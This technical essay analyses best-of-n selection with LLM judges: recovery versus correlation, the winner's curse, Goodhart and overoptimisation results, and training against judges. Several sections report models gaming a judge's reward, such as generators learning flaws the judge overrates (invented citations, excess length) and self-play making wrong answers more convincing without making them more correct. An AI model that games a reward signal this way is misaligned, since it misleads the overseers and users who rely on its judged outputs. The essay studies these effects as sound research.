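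### Judges with the same correlation and different gains

Brogden's conditions often fail for judges. One judge may be good at spotting terrible answers and unable to rank the decent ones, while another notices only excellence. Suppose that for the first judge, the answers in the lowest-scored fifth are on average 20 points worse than the rest, which are all equally good on average. For the second, the answers in the highest-scored fifth are on average 20 points better than the rest. If quality has the same overall spread in both cases, the correlation between quality and the score's percentile is also the same. The exact formula gives these gains:

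| n | Judge that spots the worst fifth | Judge that spots the best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 15.4 |

With two candidates, the judges are equally useful. With four, the first judge already provides nearly all the improvement it can, because at least one candidate almost always falls outside the worst fifth. The second keeps improving the chosen answer as candidates are added, because each is another chance to find an excellent one. A team that knew only the correlation could not tell which judge would make it worthwhile to generate sixteen candidates.

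Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast such differences from a small set of human ratings. They study a smooth form of selection that gradually gives more weight to high-scored items. They measure its strength by d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which records how far the new mix of items has moved from the original one. For weak selection,

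gain ≈ A√d + Bd, with A = √2 × Cov(O, S) / SD(S)

If the correlation and standard deviations come from a single prompt, A is √2 × ρσ, so the first term has the same ρσ as the normal formula. The coefficient B measures curvature and is zero under a joint normal distribution. In the example above, B is negative for the judge that spots bad answers, whose gain levels off early, and positive for the judge that spots excellent answers.

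Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients on 30% of the items in several collections of human ratings, including summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Forecasts with both terms had smaller errors than forecasts from A alone. This supports the view that correlation leaves out something important, but it gives little evidence of how large the omitted part is at commonly used values of n, because the forecasts only covered values of d up to 0.10. For best-of-n with untied scores, *BoNBoN Alignment* gives a divergence of log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 even for a choice between two candidates. The main experiments also pooled items from different prompts, so part of the gain could come from favouring easier prompts.

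### Predicted and observed recovery

Landesberg tested directly whether recovery equals ρ. The largest comparison used five judges on the same 500 Arena prompts, with four candidates per prompt.

| Judge | Recovery predicted from ρ | Observed recovery | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 69.4% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47% | 43.6% | −3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 47.7% | +5.7 |
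| Gemini-2.5-flash | 27% | 23.8% | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 18.6% | −4.4 |

The formula's predictions miss by 3.5 points on average, which is close for a formula with one input. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1-mini despite its lower ρ, but 500 prompts are too few to conclude much from this. In the main audit, which used 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for recovery extended about 2.2 points either way. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the interval for 500 prompts would extend about 7 points either way, which is more than any difference in the table.

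Recovery in the main audit fell short of the prediction. GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.267 but a recovery of 21.0%, and the intervals for the two figures don't quite overlap. Landesberg attributes the shortfall largely to tied scores, which the formula assumes don't occur. The mathematics problems fit the prediction better than one might expect, given that right-or-wrong labels are far from normally distributed. Their ρ was 0.30 and their recovery was 31.8% at four candidates.

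Four other tests missed by more than 10 points.

| Test | ρ | Predicted recovery | Observed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, a small judge, against GPT-5.2 labels | 0.29 | 29% | 2% |
| Pilot with 24 prompts and a single generator | 0.29 | 29% | 2.2% |
| RewardBench 2, 300 prompts | 0.63 | 63% | 86.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 300 prompts, n = 2 | 0.62 | 62% | 49.5% |

The pilot most resembles ordinary use, but it provides the weakest evidence. By the same square-root rule, the uncertainty with 24 prompts would be around 32 points either way, so the result can't distinguish a recovery of 2% from one of 29%.

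Sampling noise is a less convincing explanation for the 24-point miss on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. The correlation may be the wrong summary there. Suppose a prompt has one good answer, worth 1, and three bad ones, worth 0, and a judge gives the good answer 0.9 and the others 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The judge picks the good answer, so recovery is 100%, but the correlation is only 0.63. The unequal scores among the bad answers lower the correlation without affecting the choice.

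The reverse can happen too. Take four answers with a true quality of 90, 70, 60 and 20, and a judge that scores them 70, 60, 80 and 50. The correlation is 0.61, mainly because the judge gives the worst answer the lowest score. But it picks the answer worth 60, which is the average of the four, so recovery is zero. Either this kind of error at the top of the ranking or a large number of ties could explain the small judge's 2%, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

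Landesberg also includes a table of deployment thresholds, which gives the within-prompt correlation ρ needed to reach a given recovery at n = 4.

| Target recovery | ρ required by Landesberg's table | ρ required by the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The first row doesn't fit the paper's main result. It predicts recovery above 25% for judges with a ρ above 0.17, but GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.27 and a recovery of only 21.0%. Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B also had a ρ above 0.17, and their recovery did not exceed 25%. The higher rows agree better with the data, since Claude Sonnet 4 had a ρ of 0.42 and a recovery close to 50%. For weak judges, assuming that recovery equals ρ is safer than using the table, though even that slightly overestimated recovery for the three weakest judges on Arena prompts.

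Recovery is a share of the possible gain, which may be small, so a threshold for ρ alone, such as the value of about 0.4 that Landesberg suggests, can't establish when recovery starts to matter in practice. The paper's other figures allow an estimate of the possible gain on the Arena prompts. If perfect choice replaces the judge's choice on a random 10% of prompts, average quality is 0.785, and at 50% it is 0.812. A straight line through those points puts the judge alone at about 0.778 and perfect choice on all prompts at about 0.846. With a recovery of 21%, random choice must then be near 0.760. On a 100-point scale, the judge added about 1.8 points out of a possible 8.5, and a judge with a ρ of 0.4 would add about 3.4. That may be well worth paying for in a product with millions of users, but not where an extra 3 points makes no difference to anyone.

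### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's curse inflates the top score even if the judge is right on average, so a team should expect the selected answer to be worse than its score indicates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

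Ben-Haim's notes contain a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error averages zero.

The expected overestimate depends on n. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have normal errors, it is m(n) standard deviations of the error, with the same m(n) as in the formula for the gain. Smith and Winkler give m(n) as 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The overestimate is smaller when the options share some of their error. For example, an oil company comparing ways to develop one field may misjudge the amount of oil, which shifts all its estimates together.

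Selection can still improve the answer despite this overestimate. Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 20 points. With four candidates, the winner's score is on average 20.6 points above the prompt's average, which is the expected quality of a random answer, while its true quality is only 5.1 points above. The score therefore overestimates the gain by 15.4 points. With 16 candidates, the overestimate grows to 26.5 points and the true gain to 8.8. Under these assumptions, the true gain is ρ² times the apparent gain, here a quarter, at every n.

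Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values spaced Δ apart and errors with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in their original disappointment figures.

| Distance Δ | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
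|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the distance between options is zero, they are identical and no choice can be bad, yet the overestimate is largest. At a distance of 1, the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by about half a standard deviation. A large gap between the winner's score and its measured quality is therefore not evidence that selection did harm. To find out whether it did, a team has to compare the winner's true quality with that of a random candidate.

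Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. When all the candidates for a prompt have the same prior and equally reliable scores, this adjustment lowers the winner's score without changing which candidate wins. The choice can change if some scores are less reliable than others, for example because the judge scores long answers less accurately. A long answer with a slightly higher score might then lose to a short one. Ben-Haim objects that the adjustment requires probability distributions that the decision-maker may not have.

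Another approach is to choose with one half of the data and evaluate with the other. If the halves then swap roles, this is called cross-fitting. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper on estimating the effect of the best-performing treatment, finds that cross-fitting performs best when the treatments are similar. The equivalent for a judge would be to score every candidate twice, choose by one score and report the other. This removes the upward bias from random variation in the judge's scores. But if the judge consistently overrates long answers, both scores for a long answer will be too high.

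## When more candidates make the chosen answer worse

A judge's scores can have a positive correlation with true quality and still lead the system to pick worse answers than random choice would. Whether this happens depends on the answers that score highest. For one prompt, let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the score. By the exact formula for the gain, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

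Q(n) = ∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, Q(n) approaches the average quality of the highest-scored answers. The correlation between score and quality depends on answers across the whole range of scores, so a few bad answers at the top may barely lower it.

### A flaw in one candidate out of a hundred

Suppose 1% of a generator's answers to a prompt contain a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence, such as an invented but impressive citation. The judge scores these answers above all others, and their true quality is 0 on a 100-point scale. The other candidates have an average quality of 50, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5. If even one of the n candidates has the flaw, the system returns an answer worth 0. Otherwise, the normal formula applies, and

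Q(n) = 0.99^n × (50 + 5 × m(n))

with the same m(n) as before.

| n | Chance that no candidate has the flaw | Quality if none has it | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 55.8 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| 17 | 84.3% | 59.0 | 49.7 |
| 18 | 83.5% | 59.1 | 49.3 |
| 32 | 72.5% | 60.3 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 62.5 | 22.9 |

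Expected quality peaks at five candidates. From 18 candidates on, the system would do better to generate and return a single answer. The judge still ranks ordinary candidates correctly more often than not, but each extra candidate improves the choice among them by less, while still having a 1% chance of containing the flaw.

This is hard to detect from the correlation. If the flawed answers score four standard deviations above the average of the others, the within-prompt correlation over all candidates is still about 0.25, close to GPT-5's 0.27 in Landesberg's audit. A correlation of this size therefore can't rule out such a flaw in GPT-5, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 has one.

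If the flaw is rarer, the harm begins at a larger n. When one candidate in a thousand has the flaw, quality peaks at about 58.5 near n = 34 and falls below that of a single draw at around n = 250. The harm also depends on how bad the flawed answers are. If they had a quality of 45, a large n would lower quality by at most about five points compared with a single draw. If they had a quality of 55, a large n would lose some of the possible gain, but the chosen answer would still be better on average than a random one.

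### Errors unrelated to quality

Some judges make large errors and never do this kind of harm. Suppose the score is S = O + X, where the error X is independent of O. Such a judge is as likely to overrate a poor answer by ten points as a good one. The gain is the covariance between O and the selection weight W, which rises with the score. Splitting that covariance by the size of the error gives

gain = E[Cov(O, W | X)] + Cov(E[O | X], E[W | X])

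Among answers with the same error, a better answer has a higher score and therefore a higher weight, so the covariance between quality and weight can't be negative. The first term is an average of these covariances, so it can't be negative either. The second term is zero because quality and error are independent, which makes the average quality the same for every value of the error. The gain is therefore zero or positive for every n.

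Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a similar result in a 2023 series of forum posts. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that if the error is independent, a random pick from all answers above some score is never worse on average than a random pick from all answers. Best-of-n is closely related to this kind of selection because, once the runner-up's score is known, the winner is equivalent to a random pick from all the higher-scoring answers the generator might write.

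The guarantee covers only the comparison with random choice, so going from a few candidates to many can still make the answer worse. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and a judge gives correct ones 1 point and incorrect ones 0, but adds 3 points to a random 1% of all candidates. The chance that the chosen answer is correct rises from 50% at n = 1 to 96% at n = 7. It falls to 76% at n = 100, because the highest score then often belongs to an incorrect candidate with the bonus. It rises again to 99% at n = 1,000, because at least one correct candidate almost always has the bonus too.

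### Rare but very large errors

With independent errors, the gain at large n depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An answer that scores 40 points above average is then expected to be 20 points better than average, with error adding the other 20, because two moderately high values are more likely than one extremely high value. Expected quality therefore keeps rising with the score.

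An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. With such an error, a huge score most likely comes from a single huge error, and the answer is probably ordinary. The table compares the normal error with one whose chance of exceeding x points is (10/x)², for x of 10 or more. True quality is normal with σ = 10 in both cases.

| Answers considered | Quality above average, normal error | Quality above average, heavy-tailed error |
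|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored 1% | 18.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Highest-scored 0.01% | 28.0 points | 0.2 points |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about the average quality of answers that score above a threshold. This average returns to the overall average as the threshold rises if the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and the chance of very high quality shrinks sufficiently faster than the chance of a very large error. For best-of-n, the gain therefore shrinks to zero as n grows. They also prove that if large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a normal distribution, average quality keeps rising for as long as the quality scale allows. The first post of the forum series, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concludes that people should limit how hard they optimise under heavy-tailed error but needn't do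 so under light-tailed error.

"Catastrophic" here means that selection doesn't improve the answer. The operator pays for n answers, and the user gets one of average quality. This outcome is milder than the one in the example with the flaw.

Kwa and colleagues note that designers can sometimes transform a heavy-tailed reward into a bounded one. This may help when a generator trains on the size of the reward, but it doesn't help best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Capping the scores can change the choice only by creating ties.

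To see whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify, but a generator wouldn't normally write such sequences. The team also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under the generator, so no realistic number of candidates would include it.

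These results suggest that errors are light-tailed, but the tests measured only scores, because nobody had the true quality needed to measure errors. The tests also covered only two fairly small models from several years ago. The favourable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

### Errors that favour worse answers

Selection does worse than random choice only if the judge's errors depend on quality in a way that puts bad answers at the top. This can happen even when the judge doesn't overrate bad answers on average. Suppose half of the candidates have a quality of 60, and the judge scores each of them 60. The other half have a quality of 40, and the judge scores each of them either 10 or 70 with equal chance. The judge's average score is correct for both groups, and the correlation between score and quality is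 0.43.

| n | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 41.1 |

With two candidates, picking the highest-scored answer is no better than picking at random. With four, it is worse, because there is a 68% chance that at least one of the bad candidates scores 70. The judge's only flaw is that its scores are noisier for bad answers than for good ones, and picking the highest score favors answers with noisier scores. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a more extreme example of the same type, in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and the highest-scored answers are still worse than random ones.

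Errors of this kind can arise when best-of-n selects answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Best-of-n then selects the longest answers, including some that are too long. The scoring error grows with length, and past a certain length, choosing longer answers makes the result worse.

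### The measurement from 2022

In a classic study, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Their generator had 1.2 billion parameters. A "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers and compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and used the rest for validation.

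They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight W over the selected answers. Since W = n × F^(n−1), where F is the winner's score percentile,

KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log F] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log F averages −1/n for the highest of n candidates. The divergence doesn't depend on the judge, as long as scores don't tie. The table shows that the divergence and its square root d both grow slowly with n.

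| n | KL | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

With the average gold score of a random answer set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve described the gold score of the selected answers:

R = d × (α − β × d)

The coefficient α gives the initial rise, and β gives the bend that eventually turns it into a fall. The team chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results they later got with up to 60,000 candidates. The proxy score kept rising while the true objective fell, which they called *overoptimisation*.

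The quality of the chosen answer can fall from its peak and still be better than that of a random choice. The fitted curve for the gain over random choice peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 10, the gain would disappear at about n = 740. If it peaked at n = 100, the gain would last until about n = 5 million. The example with the flaw peaks at n = 5 and loses its gain at n = 18, whereas a curve of this form with the same peak would reach zero at about n = 68. For a judge with one severe blind spot, the fitted curve is therefore a poor guide to how large n can get before selection does harm.

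Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimisation lowered the gold score less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. When the team repeated the experiment with a stronger, 6-billion-parameter generator, selection raised the gold score less, because the score started higher, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence.

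Gao and colleagues show that independent normal noise can't explain the fall, since true quality would then rise in a straight line with the score. They mainly attribute the fall to the judge failing on unusual answers, as in the length example above. Kwa and colleagues also favour an explanation in which error depends on quality, because the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They don't rule out that OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors, which could explain a fall from the peak towards zero, but not a fall below zero.

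The setup may understate or overstate the risk of selection as measured by human judgement. The gold model and the proxies came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes that human labels would have exposed. Gao and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation.

### Later measurements

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had several generators solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used a reward model called OASST to choose among the solutions. As n grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the winning score kept rising. They marked each solution right or wrong instead of scoring it with a gold model, so errors in a second reward model can't explain the decline.

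Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with newer models to measure how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Arena prompts. The team tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the gold score of the answers it picked at the best n.

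They found that this peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the team's statistical test couldn't separate it from √(log M) for that proxy, though it favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Either way, selecting safely from many more candidates requires far more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

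A theoretical model in the same paper gives a reason for this form. It treats the quality of different answers as independent normal draws and lets the judge learn about quality only from its M comparisons. The gain then has an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula only, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the strength of selection and explains why gains at first grow with the square root of the KL divergence. At n = 100 it is 2.69σ, a little above the 2.51σ that perfect choice achieves under a normal distribution. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the judge in this model has no information about the rest. Once the KL divergence passes the second limit, writing more candidates can't raise the ceiling.

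The model is much simpler than a real judge, which can apply what it has learned to answers it has never seen. A ceiling also doesn't explain why quality would fall. Aouad and colleagues did find that the fit remained good when some of their assumptions didn't hold. It was slightly less close when random label noise reversed about a third of the preferences. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones for all four prompts they examined.

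### Is best-of-n the best way to use a judge?

Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, seem to disagree about whether a system with an imperfect judge should use best-of-n at all. Both compare the selected answer with what a better model would have written, and both prove what the best possible method can guarantee. They make different assumptions about the judge and measure success differently.

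Huang and colleagues assume that the judge's average squared error, ε², is small on typical answers from the generator. Their upper limit on how far the chosen answer's average true quality falls short of the better model's has two main parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an answer as good as the better model's. The second grows as √(n × ε²).

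The second part follows from the selection weights. W never exceeds n, so the average squared error among winners is at most n times the average among random answers. If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, a winner's typical error could be as large as 0.10 with four candidates and 0.50 with a hundred. This limit overstates the error for a judge whose errors are spread evenly over the score range. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the harm grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In those cases, the judge's errors are concentrated in rare answers that a small n would almost never include.

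They also prove that choosing n well doesn't fully solve the problem. For every n, there is a case in which best-of-n falls short by an amount of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would fall short by only order ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap arises because n must be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to avoid the judge's worst errors, and sometimes no value does both well.

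Sriraman and Block instead make an assumption about how often the judge misranks two typical answers from the generator. They measure success by win rate against a fresh answer from the generator. They prove that, under these conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
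| Error of the judge | Average squared error on typical answers | Share of typical pairs in the wrong order |
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall well short of the best method | Matches the best method, up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can do harm | Can do harm |

Much of the difference arises because the papers measure success differently. Suppose almost all answers to a prompt are worth between 0.40 and 0.50, and one in a thousand is worth 1. A system that misses the rare answer and returns one worth 0.50 loses half the possible quality. It still beats a random answer 99.9% of the time, so by win rate it has lost almost nothing. The difficult cases in the first paper rely on rare answers with unusual rewards, and Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect win rate. They say the two results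 don't formally contradict each other.

They argue that the new assumptions match how people build and use judges. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error without changing any choice. They also doubt that a true numerical quality lies behind people's choices. These are good reasons to prefer pairwise error for chat or creative writing. Huang and colleagues themselves accept that squared error may make their limits too cautious.

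Win rate has a drawback too, because it counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee good average quality. Average quality is the more sensible target for medical advice or code that controls a payment system, where one terrible answer can outweigh many slightly better ones, so the warning from the first paper applies there.

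The two analyses agree when answers are either right or wrong. Average quality and win rate then amount to the same measure, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal under both. One explanation compares the generator with a better model that writes only the generator's correct answers, in the same proportions. If the generator is correct with probability p, the better model writes each correct answer 1/p times as often. No good answer is then exceptionally rare compared with the others, so finding good answers no longer conflicts with avoiding errors.

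They also agree that a large n is dangerous, and the example with the flaw shows why a low pairwise error offers little protection. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so the flaw adds only about two percentage points to the judge's pairwise error. But at n = 100 the winner has the flaw 63% of the time, and a flawed winner loses to almost any fresh answer.

Both sets of favourable results therefore depend on choosing n well, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the n at which harm begins, especially for a single prompt. An average over prompts can also hide the harm. Suppose half of a system's prompts have the 1% flaw from the example and half have no flaw. Compared with random choice, selecting from 32 candidates lowers quality from 49.5 to 43.8 on the prompts with the flaw, but raises the average over all prompts from 49.8 to 52.1.

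## A single selection compared with training against the judge

In best-of-n selection, the judge can choose only among answers that the generator would have written anyway. The generator's parameters are fixed, so it can't learn to produce the invented citations or long introductions that the judge overrates. The judge can still pick a bad answer because it has these features, but only if the generator happens to write one among the n samples.

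### The n-fold limit

Take any kind of answer, good or bad, and let q be the chance that a single draw is of that kind. The selected answer can be of that kind only if at least one of the n candidates is. This has probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which can't exceed the sum of the n separate chances. Therefore

P(selected answer is of this kind) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ n × q

The proof uses nothing about the judge. The limit holds when scores tie, and even when the judge always prefers the flaw.

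Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a serious flaw. With 16 candidates, the selected answer has the flaw with probability at most 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. If ordinary answers are worth about 50 points and flawed ones are worth 0, the flaw lowers average quality by less than 0.1 points, far less than the 5.3 points the weaker judge in the earlier example adds at n = 16. But a service that answers a million prompts a day could go from about 100 flawed answers a day to as many as 1,600, which matters if a single one can cause serious harm.

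The limit gives little protection against common flaws. If 30% of candidates have a flaw that raises the judge's score, at least one of 16 will have it 99.7% of the time.

The same limit applies to good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) considers a task where an answer succeeds only if a better model writes it at least 2n times as often as the generator does. Selection makes these answers at most n times as likely, so even with a perfect judge it succeeds at most half as often as the better model. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for best-of-n when the better model writes no answer more than n times as often as the generator does.

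### Why training has no such limit

Reinforcement learning from a judge changes the generator. The generator writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with the updated generator.

Suppose, as a simplification, that in each round a generator learns to reproduce exactly the answers that best-of-16 would select from its previous version. After two rounds, its answers are distributed like the best of 16 × 16 = 256 original draws. The table shows how the flaw's frequency changes from its initial one in 10,000 if the judge always prefers it.

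| Rounds of training | Equivalent n | Chance that an answer has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 34% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

Each round can make the flaw at most 16 times as likely, but these increases multiply across rounds. After four rounds, users get the flaw almost every time, even from a single draw.

A common model of this kind of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βS) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where S is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the optimisation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that, for bounded scores, this model approaches the best generator by the judge's standard as β grows. That generator writes only top-scoring answers, however rare they originally were.

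Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original generator. The penalty limits an average over all answers, so a rare kind of answer can still become much more common. Suppose a trained generator writes the one-in-10,000 flaw half the time but is otherwise unchanged. Its divergence is about 3.9. Best-of-n with untied scores reaches the same divergence at n = 135, where the chance of the flaw is at most 1.3%.

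Training also changes the answers the judge has to score. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to the original generator's answers is generally no longer the best fit once the generator has changed. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training may miss the best generator even with unlimited data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that selection with a large n can exploit a reward model's mistakes too.

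### When selection is not really one-step

The n-fold limit multiplies the rate at which the current generator produces a flaw. If its developers already trained it against the same judge or a similar one, a flaw that the judge scores highly may no longer be rare. Suppose training raised the flaw's frequency from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100. Selection from 16 candidates could then return an answer with that flaw 15% of the time.

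Many current models have already been trained against a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that judges its own answers during training on tasks that are hard to verify, while also learning to judge better. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes similar judging in the training of Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among models whose training appears to use written scoring criteria, though it notes that developers often document these practices only partly. If a team uses such a model to rank the model's own answers, the remaining mistakes may be mostly ones the judge can't detect.

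A system that uses the judge only to select answers can also become a training loop later. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) says that developers most commonly build preference data by sampling several answers from one model and having a person or a judge mark the better and worse ones. A company that stores the winners and losers from best-of-n already has such data. If it trains the next generator on this data, the judge's preferences affect every future candidate.

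Prompt tuning can have a similar effect without changing any parameters. Suppose a team tries twenty system prompts and keeps the one whose answers get the highest average score. The chosen prompt might make the generator sound certain in every answer, when it rarely did before. The n-fold limit doesn't restrict that change, because it applies only to selection among answers generated with the new prompt.

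### Self-play training: more approval, the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on its own judgements. For each school mathematics problem in a set from GSM8K, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers, then judged them without seeing the correct solution. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou checked the final answers against the correct solutions but did not use those solutions in training.

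The model had to answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. The table shows the results on 1,319 test problems. The acceptance rates come from the training run with the smallest effect, while the other two rows average three runs.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Correct answers | 21% | 20% |
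| Acceptance rate for correct answers | 96% | 97% |
| Acceptance rate for incorrect answers | 65% | 91% |

Zhou tested whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more convincing by freezing the original judge and giving it answers from before and after training. On a smaller test set, its false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had changed. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the incorrect answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed.

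These rates give a rough idea of how much best-of-n could still gain from this judge. If every problem had the same acceptance rates and the same share of correct candidates, a randomly chosen accepted answer would be correct about 28% of the time before training, seven points more than a random answer. After training, it would be correct about 21% of the time, one point more than a random answer. Zhou pooled answers to different problems, so these figures don't directly measure the change in within-prompt correlation, but they suggest that training removed most of the gain available from selecting with this judge.

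The effect depends heavily on how many mistakes the generator makes. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct can't be larger than the share that are incorrect, because accepted answers can outnumber correct ones only if the judge accepts incorrect answers. When the 4B model could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was only about nine points. With a Gemma model as both generator and judge, approval rose without an improvement in accuracy in three of five training runs and didn't rise in the other two.

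People can be misled in the same way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on human preferences opened a gap between a model's apparent and actual performance.

### The same pattern without training

Zhou also looked for the pattern in best-of-n selection, using 120 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. Unit tests hidden from the judge determined which programs were correct.

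With one candidate, the judge accepted about 47% of programs and 27% were correct. With 16 candidates, it accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% were correct. The gap between the acceptance rate and the correctness rate grew from about 20 to 59 percentage points.

Most of that growth doesn't show that selection did harm, because a judge that accepts almost half of all programs will usually accept at least one of 16. The more important result is that correctness rose by only about two points.

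This gain is surprisingly small given the same judge's results in a separate test on single programs, where it accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of incorrect ones. If those rates held for every problem, and 30% of the candidates for each problem were correct, choosing an accepted program would raise the chance of a correct answer from 30% to about 46%. The judge's scores may have mainly reflected which problems were easy, or few problems may have had both correct and incorrect candidates to choose between.

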